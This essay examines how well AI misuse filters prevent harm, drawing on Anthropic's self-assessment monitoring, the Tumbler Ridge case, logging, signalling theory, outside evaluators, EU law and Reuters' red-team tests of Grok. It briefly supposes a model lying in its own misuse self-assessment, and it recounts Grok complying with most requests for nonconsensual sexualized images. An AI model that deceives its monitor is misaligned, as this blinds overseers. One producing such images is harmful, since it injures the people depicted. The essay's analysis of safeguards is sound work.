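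OpenAI's role has continued to grow. The Intercept obtained records that include a contract covering OpenAI's deployment on classified networks. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that on August 31, after months of security testing, the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its approved tools for unclassified work. Such testing doesn't necessarily cover whether a filter can tell permitted analysis from prohibited surveillance, and no public test of OpenAI's military classifiers has settled that question.

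Google reportedly went further than OpenAI and agreed to adjust its filters at the government's request. Such a filter can still block misuse that the Pentagon presumably wants to prevent, such as a junior analyst looking up an ex-partner's movements. But if the Pentagon's leaders decided that a programme of domestic surveillance was lawful, they could ask Google to adjust the filter to allow it. A classifier from Palantir might have had the same weakness, because Palantir also sells to the Pentagon and would have had to keep its customer satisfied.

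## From a flagged request to a prevented harm

When a filter flags a request for a scam script and a bank's chatbot refuses it, the fraudster can still reword the request, open another account or try a different chatbot. Whether the flag protects anyone therefore depends on what the bank and the other companies involved do next.

### The steps after a flag

The first step is to stop the request. A filter that only records its verdicts doesn't do this, and even when the request is blocked, the fraudster learns that something in it triggered the filter.

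Next, someone has to look at the account. In the earlier example, the bank's filter raised 10,083 flags per million requests, and 84 of them were correct. A reviewer who reads 200 flags a day would need about 50 working days to read them all, and the fraudster may be finished long before then. The bank therefore needs a way to decide which flags to read first.

If the reviewer confirms the misuse, the company has to act against the person. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) says the company may warn users or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. A warning may be enough for a curious teenager, but it mostly teaches a professional to be more careful. A ban closes an account, but the person can open a new one. The company can also report the person to the police, who have powers the company lacks, but the person may be harmless.

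Finally, the company can use the case to improve the filter. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used what it learned to update its classifiers and probes. A company can't do this if it keeps no record of what users wrote.

Some investigations don't start with a filter. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists outside intelligence partners and public sources among the ways the company learns of misuse, so filters don't account for every ban.

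### Multiplying the steps

A simple formula puts these steps together:

share of harm prevented = c × r × a × (1 − d)

Here c is coverage, r is recall when people are trying to evade the filter, a is the chance that a flag leads to effective action, and d is the share of stopped users who get equal help elsewhere. Each term applies only to the cases that remain after the one before it.

Suppose that c is 0.6, r is 0.8, a is 0.9 and d is 0.5 (all invented values). The share is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.216, so a filter with 80% recall prevents about 22% of the harm. The table shows the result when only one value changes.

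| Change | Harm prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Every flag leads to effective action (a = 1) | 24% |
| The filter misses nothing it covers (r = 1) | 27% |
| The filter covers every harmful use (c = 1) | 36% |
| No stopped user finds equal help elsewhere (d = 0) | 43% |
| Only one flag in ten leads to effective action (a = 0.1) | 2% |

The product of the four numbers can never be higher than the smallest of them. If only one flag in ten leads to action, perfect recall would raise the share of harm prevented from 2.4% to just 3%. A company in that position should hire reviewers before it buys a better classifier.

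Late action counts as partly effective. If a scam ring would have robbed ten people a week for ten weeks and the company shuts it down after three weeks, the shutdown prevents 70 of the 100 robberies, so a is 0.7 for that ring.

The terms also have to measure harm rather than the number of people. Suppose 90 amateurs would each steal $100 and ten professionals would each steal $10,000. A filter that stops half the amateurs and none of the professionals stops 45% of the thieves but prevents only about 4% of the losses.

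Nobody has published all four terms for a real filter. Evidence on coverage and evasion comes mainly from tests like those described earlier, and evidence on action mainly from companies' accounts of their own cases.

### Checking the conversation afterwards

The best recent evidence on finding misuse in real traffic comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Claude can judge each conversation right after it answers. The system adds a short hidden instruction, and Claude reports the type of harm (if any), a priority score for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence reason. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

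The 78% measures agreement with a stronger classifier, so it isn't true recall. If that classifier finds only 80% of truly harmful conversations, and self-assessment finds none of the rest, self-assessment's true recall is 0.78 × 0.80, or about 62%. The Chinese news article *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Claude learned to make these assessments from examples written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Claude will probably also miss anything that Mythos Preview doesn't recognize as harmful.

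The method needs little extra computing because the model has already processed the conversation. 凤凰网 puts the extra at under 2%, while having a separate model reread everything can take nearly a quarter of a system's computing. The method also works well on some harms it wasn't trained on. When Anthropic removed all the fraud examples from the training data, Claude still caught at least 80% of the fraud in the test. This matters because criminals also do harm that falls outside the categories on a supplier's list.

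Self-assessment did much worse as a live filter. According to 凤凰网, using it to block requests only reduced attackers' success rate from 79% to 54%, because each block gave them a clue about what to change. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background, where users can't see its results. Every night, the system groups the flags by organisation and sends the safety team accounts with several serious flags in one day.

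Grouping flags by account makes the 1% false-positive rate much less of a problem. Suppose a harmless account has 20 conversations a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag. The chance of at least one flag is about 18%, but the chance of three or more (an illustrative cutoff) is about 0.1%. If a fraudster has five harmful conversations in a day and the check has a 78% chance of catching each one, the chance of at least three flags is about 93%. In practice, false flags aren't independent, since a security tester may set off dozens in a day for legitimate reasons. 凤凰网 reports that administrators can add an exemption for approved research.

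When a filter works in the background, the user already has the answer by the time the filter flags the request. This delay is acceptable against a scam ring that needs help every day, because a ban still disrupts its later work, but a ban comes too late to stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

Zhang and colleagues say that since Anthropic began using self-assessment in June, it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. 凤凰网 reports that in one case, self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, and Anthropic sent evidence to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, it led Anthropic to a gang that was using Claude to automate scams that win victims' trust and then take their savings. These are successes, but the first also suggests that a lot of misuse can get through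 before anyone acts.

The method needs access to the running model, as a probe does, so an outside vendor couldn't easily copy it. A future model could also mislead its users and then lie about it in the assessment.

### What companies catch, and how late

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one set of cases, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, stole several victims' keys to AI services. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

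Banning that account would have cut off the company that owned the key, and the thief could have moved on to another stolen key. To catch this kind of misuse, someone has to notice unusual activity on an ordinary customer's account.

Three weeks is slow for these attacks. In one case, the attackers went from first access to stealing data in bulk within hours. In another, they turned one stolen credential into full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A nightly review would have come too late for either victim, though it could have protected later ones. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case, but by then one technology provider had lost more than a terabyte of data.

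David Stiefel works on biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. In its *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, he says the most encouraging part is that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts and used them to improve its safeguards. That is a fair reading of the cases in Anthropic's report, but the company can only describe misuse it found, and it says it chose the most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse". The report therefore can't show what share of misuse Anthropic catches, or how quickly it usually does so.

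Only one of the cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or the Mythos models. Anthropic mentions the strong safeguards on these models, and they may well be the reason. But Fable 5 came out only in June and was unavailable for part of that month, so people had little time to try misusing it. Some may also have chosen Anthropic's less protected models, in which case the filter moved the misuse to those models without preventing it.

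Ban totals are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. Anthropic can also ban people for breaking its terms of service or its rules on where Claude is available, so many of these users may have done nothing dangerous. A rising total could mean more misuse, better detection, or the same people opening new accounts.

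### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, six of them at a school. OpenAI had already banned the attacker's ChatGPT account, which its abuse detection flagged in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). OpenAI considered telling the police but decided not to. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to do so.

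In this case, detection worked and the failure came afterwards. Seek Your Sounds reports that OpenAI's rule was to contact the police only if an account showed "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The attack came eight months after the ban. Someone who is serious about violence but hasn't set a date might never meet the imminence test, so OpenAI's staff could have applied the rule correctly and still missed the danger.

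The ban also failed. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the attacker used a second account to get past the systems meant to keep banned users from returning. OpenAI found that account only after police named the attacker publicly.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, arguing that a warning to the police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the suit alleges safety staff recommended contacting the police and were overruled by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders. The allegation is based on what whistleblowers told the Wall Street Journal. Altman had apologised to the town in April for the failure to alert the police.

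Outsiders can't easily judge whether OpenAI's decision was reasonable at the time. The province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). It's also uncertain what the police would have done with a report. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, notes that the authorities are still examining other parts of the case, including mental health support and the attacker's access to weapons.

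There are good reasons not to report every flagged user to the police. OpenAI says it avoids over-enforcement partly because a police visit to someone's home can be distressing. Suppose 1,000 flagged users write about violence and one of them will go on to attack. Reporting all of them would give the police a chance to stop the attack, but it would also send officers to the homes of 999 people who were never going to hurt anyone. Some of those people would be novelists, and others would be in distress and might stop talking to anyone about it.

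A company's threshold for reporting concerns affects the public more than the company. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called it unacceptable for AI companies to decide alone whether to report such concerns. He wants a national threshold, but companies still use their own. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two conversations that Anthropic voluntarily reported to the police within six weeks, and notes that the company has published no threshold for either.

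### When the vendor has no accounts

OpenAI could at least ban the attacker, because it ran the product and controlled the attacker's account. The vendor of the bank's filter can't warn the fraudster, close the account or give the police a name. The bank has to do all of that, and the vendor may never learn whether it did.

Model developers have the same problem when other companies build on their models. Anthropic tells these companies that they are best placed to deal with the risks of their own products, because they control the design and the user base. When customers reach Claude through another company's platform, Anthropic says it coordinates with that platform on enforcement. Each extra company adds a point at which an alert can get lost. If the vendor passes on 90% of serious flags, the bank reads 80% of those, and it acts in time on 70% of the ones it reads, then a is 0.9 × 0.8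 × 0.7, or about 0.5. (These numbers are invented too.)

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards deliberately leave the last steps to customers, who can review the flags themselves. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security managers that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". The arrangement was in beta testing in late November, according to *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026).

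For a bank, this could work better than review by Anthropic. The bank can phone an employee whose account is behaving oddly, and it has a strong reason to act if a thief has stolen the employee's password. The arrangement works badly when the customer is doing wrong. If the alerts had gone only to the customer behind the 100,000 child-abuse violations, that customer might have ignored them.

### When nobody keeps the logs

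Without logs, a company can't connect related requests. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. A company that checks each request and then deletes it can still block the obviously harmful ones, but it can't review earlier requests when a new clue appears.

Anthropic's contractor chats are an example of filtering without records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use turned off both the biology filter's blocking and its logging for contractors. The classifier could still flag a conversation, but nobody received the flag, so a in the formula was zero however good the classifier was.

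Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the transcripts from the affected period. The model marked 1,197 as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. Testing a model's safeguards involves asking dangerous questions, so a high-risk mark doesn't mean that anyone intended harm. But Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors. If Anthropic had deleted the raw transcripts to protect privacy, it could not have run this search.

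Keeping logs is also risky, because thieves can steal them and staff can misuse them. A company could reduce this risk by storing only what it needs to connect related requests, though it may not know in advance what that is.

### Where stopped users go

Displacement, d in the formula, has the weakest evidence of any term. When a company bans someone, it usually can't see what they do next. The attacker in Tumbler Ridge went back to ChatGPT after being banned, which shows that a ban can fail but not how many people move to other models. An investigator who seized a fraudster's computer could see which chatbots the fraudster tried next, but no AI company can see this from its own records.

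The indirect evidence suggests that d varies widely by task. For scam scripts, which almost any chatbot can write, d may be close to 1 unless the fraudster gives up easily. It may start out low for the most advanced hacking, because few models are good enough to help with it.

The value of d probably won't stay low. AISI estimates that open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones, so many stopped users could soon find equal help elsewhere. With the other invented values unchanged, an equally good filter would prevent 39% of the harm when d was 0.1 but only 4% when d was 0.9.

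Some people who could turn to another model won't do so. Running an open-weight model takes some skill and, for the largest ones, expensive computers. Some people will lose interest after a refusal, and some will be frightened off by a warning. Others never type the request because they expect the company to report them. These people don't appear in the logs, so the formula omits them because it starts from attempted misuse.

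Counts of blocked requests don't show how much harm a filter prevents. To measure that directly, researchers would have to compare harm with and without the filter, and few companies would switch off a filter against serious crime to find out. Researchers could instead compare crime before and after a filter's launch, but new models, new scams and changes in policing would also affect the numbers.

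## What a filter proves to outsiders

A customer deciding whether to trust the bank's chatbot can't measure its filter's recall or find out what happened after it flagged something. They may see only a line on the bank's website saying that a leading safety filter protects the service. That line should reassure them less if many careless banks could truthfully publish it too.

### How far a filter should shift a belief

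Suppose half of all firms that use AI are careful about misuse and half are careless. Filters are cheap and corporate customers ask for them, so 95% of the careful firms buy one, and so do 80% of the careless ones. (All these numbers are invented.) An outsider learns that a firm has a filter. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the chance that the firm is careful:

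(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

The outsider's belief has moved from 50% to only 54%. Now suppose independent experts offer to attack any firm's filter, and that 70% of careful firms but only 10% of careless ones would pass and publish the result. A pass moves the belief much further:

(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.88

| What the outsider learns | Careful firms | Careless firms | Belief that the firm is careful |
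|---|---|---|---|
| It has a filter | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| It has no filter | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| It passed a test and published the result | 70% | 10% | 88% |
| It has published no pass | 30% | 90% | 25% |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two kinds of firm. That ratio is 95 to 80, or about 1.2, for owning a filter and 7 for passing the test. Outsiders therefore have little reason to relax because a company has a filter, but the lack of one is much stronger evidence and a good reason to worry.

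Even a pass can mislead. If only 10% of firms are careful, a pass raises the probability that a firm is careful to just 44%. Firms may also take the test repeatedly and publish only the pass. If careful firms have a 70% chance of passing each independent attempt, careless firms have a 10% chance, and every firm gets five attempts, nearly all careful firms and 41% of careless ones will pass at least once. A published pass then raises the probability that a firm is careful from 50% to only 71%. Testers can prevent this by announcing each test before they run it.

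### Cheap signals

"Job Market Signaling" (Michael Spence, 1973) explains why some signals are informative. Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see a degree. If able people can earn a degree with less effort than others, they may be the only ones who find it worth earning. Employers can then infer ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful.

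Suppose a firm that looks safe wins $1 million in contracts. A filter costs any firm $100,000, so careful and careless firms both buy one. Passing a hard test costs a careful firm $300,000 but a careless firm $2 million, because the careless firm has to rebuild its filter and hire reviewers. Only the careful firm gains by taking the test. If the contracts were worth $3 million, careless firms would pay for the repairs too. Passing would then be weaker evidence of a firm's motives, but the public would be better protected.

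The security expert Bruce Schneier uses the term "security theater" for measures that mainly reassure people. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) gives the example of electronic ankle bracelets that set off an alarm if someone carries a baby out of a maternity ward. A baby in the United States had about a 1-in-375,000 chance of being abducted, so Schneier thinks hospitals used the bracelets mainly to calm mothers. He defends this because the mothers were more afraid than the risk justified, and the bracelets brought their fear closer to the actual risk. But companies and politicians more often use security theater to make people feel safe without doing the hard work of protecting them.

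Schneier could judge the bracelets because the abduction rate was public. Nobody outside the bank knows how many scams its chatbot assists, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter corrects an exaggerated fear or creates false comfort.

Outsiders may also pay a company for the appearance of security. *When 'Security Theater' Makes (Perverse) Sense* (2004) quotes Schneier's account of a company that X-rayed everyone's bags at the entrance. Schneier walked through without putting a bag on the machine, and nobody noticed. The head of security explained that the machine, along with dogs that searched the building a couple of times a week, had earned the company a $5 million reduction from its insurer. A bank might buy a filter for the same reason if its insurer asks only whether it has one.

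An inspection doesn't necessarily solve this. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described "rituals of verification", in which auditors check that an organisation has a system of controls and the paperwork for it, but hardly look at the work itself. An auditor could confirm that the bank has a written policy, a threshold and a log without asking the chatbot for a scam script, so a filter in detect mode could pass even if nobody monitors it.

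Safety scores can also mislead. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) analysed safety benchmarks across dozens of models and found that many scores rose with the models' general abilities and the computing used to train them. A company can therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as a gain in safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. The researchers want safety measures that don't simply track ability. Resistance to jailbreaks seems to be one, since smarter models don't seem much harder to jailbreak.

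### What makes a filter checkable

An outsider has much better grounds for trusting a filter when the company provides the following:

- A published policy that covers hard cases.
- Error rates at the threshold in use, measured on traffic like the real traffic.
- Outside testers who choose their own tests and may publish failures. If the company can suppress a bad result, the absence of bad results proves little.
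- Incident reports, including any period when the filter was off.
- Notice of changes, because a test describes only the version that the testers attacked.
- A penalty for failure.

A penalty can make a simple promise informative. Suppose a promise of 95% recall wins $1 million in contracts, but a firm that breaks it pays $5 million if anyone finds out. A careless firm with a 40% chance of exposure would pay $2 million on average, so it is better off not making the promise. A careful firm with a 2% chance would pay an average of $100,000 and still gain by making it.

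Openness can also help attackers. For example, access to the exact policy behind OpenAI's filter probably helped AISI's testers. A company can reasonably publish its rules in general terms and give the exact wording only to testers, as long as the testers can report any mismatch between the published rules and the exact wording.

Vendors give outsiders the best evidence about a filter's policy, meaning what it is set to block. Microsoft and OpenAI both list their filters' categories, and Microsoft also publishes its default thresholds. Evidence about errors is weaker because it comes largely from benchmarks, including some that a vendor helped sponsor, rather than from the kind of traffic a customer such as a bank would have. Vendors' terms of service also restrict outside testing, and automatic updates like AWS's can make an old test result out of date.

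Developers' system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, contain more information. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 reported missed harm, wrongly blocked work and outside testers' partial successes. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra acknowledged that universal jailbreaks probably exist. Such admissions are more convincing than good scores, because a careless company has less reason to publish them. But the developer still chooses what to include. When Anthropic loosened its biology filter in August, it announced the drop in fallbacks but gave no miss rate.

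### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies say they can't publish everything, because some details would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes letting outsiders see the confidential material and tell the public what they conclude. In October, the company began giving "employee-like" access to staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. The company can, however, require METR to redact certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

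METR soon publicly disagreed in part with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left that finding out.

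Outsiders may be able to read an assessment's conclusion without being able to check the evidence behind it. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British parliament, wrote to ask about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

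Outsiders therefore have to trust METR, and not everyone does. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that comparable ties would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. METR's later disagreement with Anthropic weakens the charge that it can't be independent, but doesn't affect the point about authority, since METR can only publish and can't order changes as a bank supervisor can.

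OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff do not have access comparable to an OpenAI employee's. They get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

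Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post on the blog thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot, which OpenAI undertook voluntarily, but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise.

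The most useful of these terms let evaluators describe their own restrictions. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If OpenAI declines to confirm something that employees told Apollo, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers can then tell whether an evaluator that reports no problems was allowed to look for them.

So far, the access has produced little evidence about content filters. The METR reports cover the risks and speed of automated research, and OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. The plans closest to a filter test are METR's proposed assessment of OpenAI's monitoring and a plan for Accenture, a consulting firm, to test safeguards on Anthropic's models, described in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture and Anthropic each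 expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, so Accenture has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to fund their work.

### What European law asks

A regulator has powers that a company can't revoke. The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It lets the European Commission fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

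The Act doesn't require these developers to use a filter. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, lists input and output filtering among several possible safeguards. Developers who sign it commit to safeguards that withstand deliberate attack and, with some exceptions, to evaluation by independent outsiders.

The European rules cover incident reports and penalties from the list above well, but published error rates less well. Developers that follow the Code send a detailed report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, but the public gets at most a summary, so a customer has to trust that officials read the report and would act on it. These duties fall on the developers of large models, so a vendor that only sells filters to banks will generally have none of them.

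### The limits on Grok

In January 2026, xAI announced a safeguard for Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, and officials and journalists reacted within days. Users had been using Grok to make sexualized images of real women and children without their consent, and researchers had found it producing thousands of such images an hour. On January 9, xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune.

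Five days later, the company went further, saying it had "implemented technological measures" to stop "the Grok account" editing images of real people in revealing clothing, according to Pakistan Today's *xAI puts limits on Grok image editing after concerns from California, Europe* (2026). The limit applied to paying subscribers too. X also said it would block such images where they are illegal, including in Britain, according to TechSpot. The same day, xAI's owner, Elon Musk, asked on X whether anyone could "break Grok image moderation".

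Many officials responded favorably. TechSpot reported that the British government claimed "vindication" and that Ofcom, the country's media regulator, called the change a "welcome development" but kept its investigation open. The Philippines and Malaysia lifted their blocks on Grok, according to a Reuters report republished by LexisNexis. The European Commission said only that it would assess the changes carefully, and on January 26 it announced an investigation of X.

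Journalists tested Grok's limits on sexualized images. TechSpot cites a report in The Verge that people in Britain could still use X's apps or websites to undress pictures of real women. Nine Reuters reporters then gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized versions, often adding that the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between January 14 and 16. In 17 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it that they would use the images to degrade the person. On January 27 and 28, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%).

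The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of improvement. If nothing had changed, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The prompts may also have differed, and xAI would not say what it had changed.

Reuters' sample was small and the reporters chose their own prompts, so 67% isn't an estimate of how often Grok complied with such requests in general. The reporters also didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which Grok may have blocked more reliably. But ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined every identical or nearly identical request, which shows that a company could block such requests.

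What the measures covered explains part of the gap between the announcement and the tests. Reuters found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing the flood of sexualized images, but the separate chatbot still made them. The worldwide limit on editing mentioned only "the Grok account", so in places without the extra block, the chatbot could have kept making such images even if the new measures had worked perfectly. But X had said it would block such images in Britain, so The Verge's finding suggests that the measures failed there.

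Outsiders also couldn't tell what stopped the images when Grok didn't comply. It failed to produce the requested image 24 times in the two rounds, but described the request as inappropriate only seven times. In other cases it gave a generic error, didn't answer, or drew somebody else. Some of these may have been filter blocks and others ordinary malfunctions.

The European Commission's caution fit the evidence better than lifting the blocks did. Before lifting a block, officials could have asked for a test like the one nine reporters ran in a few days. Regular figures also help, because they let a regulator recognize an improvement and still judge it insufficient. In October, Ofcom (2026) announced that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles suspected hate and terror content that users flag. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*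 (2026) describes Ofcom as still concerned, although X was responding faster. X's figures don't cover Grok's images.

### In defence of imperfect filters

A filter that misses a lot can still make a company more accountable, partly because it creates records. OpenAI's flag on the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account didn't prevent the shooting, but British Columbia can now argue in court that OpenAI had a warning. If OpenAI had never checked for violent content, the province would have much less evidence for that claim.

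Filters also make some violations deliberate. An analyst who gets past a military filter by misdescribing the data has to write down a lie, which an investigator may later find if anyone keeps the log. Without a filter, the same analyst could break the rule through carelessness and honestly claim not to have known it. Intent can also matter legally. A British lawyer told Reuters that xAI might face criminal liability if someone proved it had deliberately set up Grok to make nonconsensual sexualized images.

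Employees benefit too, because an engineer whose manager wants to remove a category from the filter can point to the policy and ask for the instruction in writing. Microsoft's approval form for turning off its main filters has a similar effect, since one person has to request the change and another has to approve it. This makes a filter useful as an accountability signal, meaning evidence that an organisation takes a duty seriously and that others can hold it to that duty. The value of that signal depends on the quality of the records and on who can see them.

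Reassurance can be useful in its own right. Schneier thinks tamper-resistant packaging did little to stop poisoners but brought people's exaggerated fear of medicines closer to the small real risk. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* argues that many people would not have flown without airport checkpoints, even though they did little to prevent hijackings. If customers avoid the bank's chatbot because they overestimate the danger, they may miss its advice on recognizing scams. A bank that has tested its filter and published the results is entitled to reassure them.

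### When reassurance does harm

The same reassurance can quiet people who have good reason to complain. Amodei suspected this was the purpose of Palantir's offer. The Grok case is better evidence, because two governments lifted their blocks on the chatbot while it was still producing the images.

A third-party filter can also let the bank and the vendor blame each other, so that neither takes responsibility. After a scam, the bank can say that it bought a respected product, the vendor can reply that the bank chose the threshold and should have tested it, and both may be right. A contract can prevent some of this by stating which company is responsible for which failure, but the victim usually hasn't seen it.

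A filter does the most harm when it replaces a stronger limit. Suppose the bank could confine its chatbot to a few hundred approved answers, which would prevent 90% of misuse, but instead buys a filter that prevents 22%. The filter is a clear improvement over no safeguard, but it lets through almost eight times as much misuse as the approved answers would. Anthropic faced a similar choice in the Pentagon talks and did not regard a classifier as a substitute for limits in the contract.

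Refusing a contract looks like the kind of costly signal Spence described. But Sanders and Schneier (2026) call Anthropic's stance "primarily posturing" in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*. They argue that a reputation for morality has market value and may well have been worth the lost contracts. If so, a company that cared only about profit might have done the same, and the refusal is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. They wrote within days of the break, before a federal appeals court upheld the government's labelling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, so the refusal may have cost more than they expected.

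Sanders and Schneier conclude that the public shouldn't depend on any company's character. They argue that if people find mass surveillance or autonomous weapons unacceptable, the law should restrict them. Legislators are less likely to pass such a law if they mistake a filter for proof that a company has already solved the problem.
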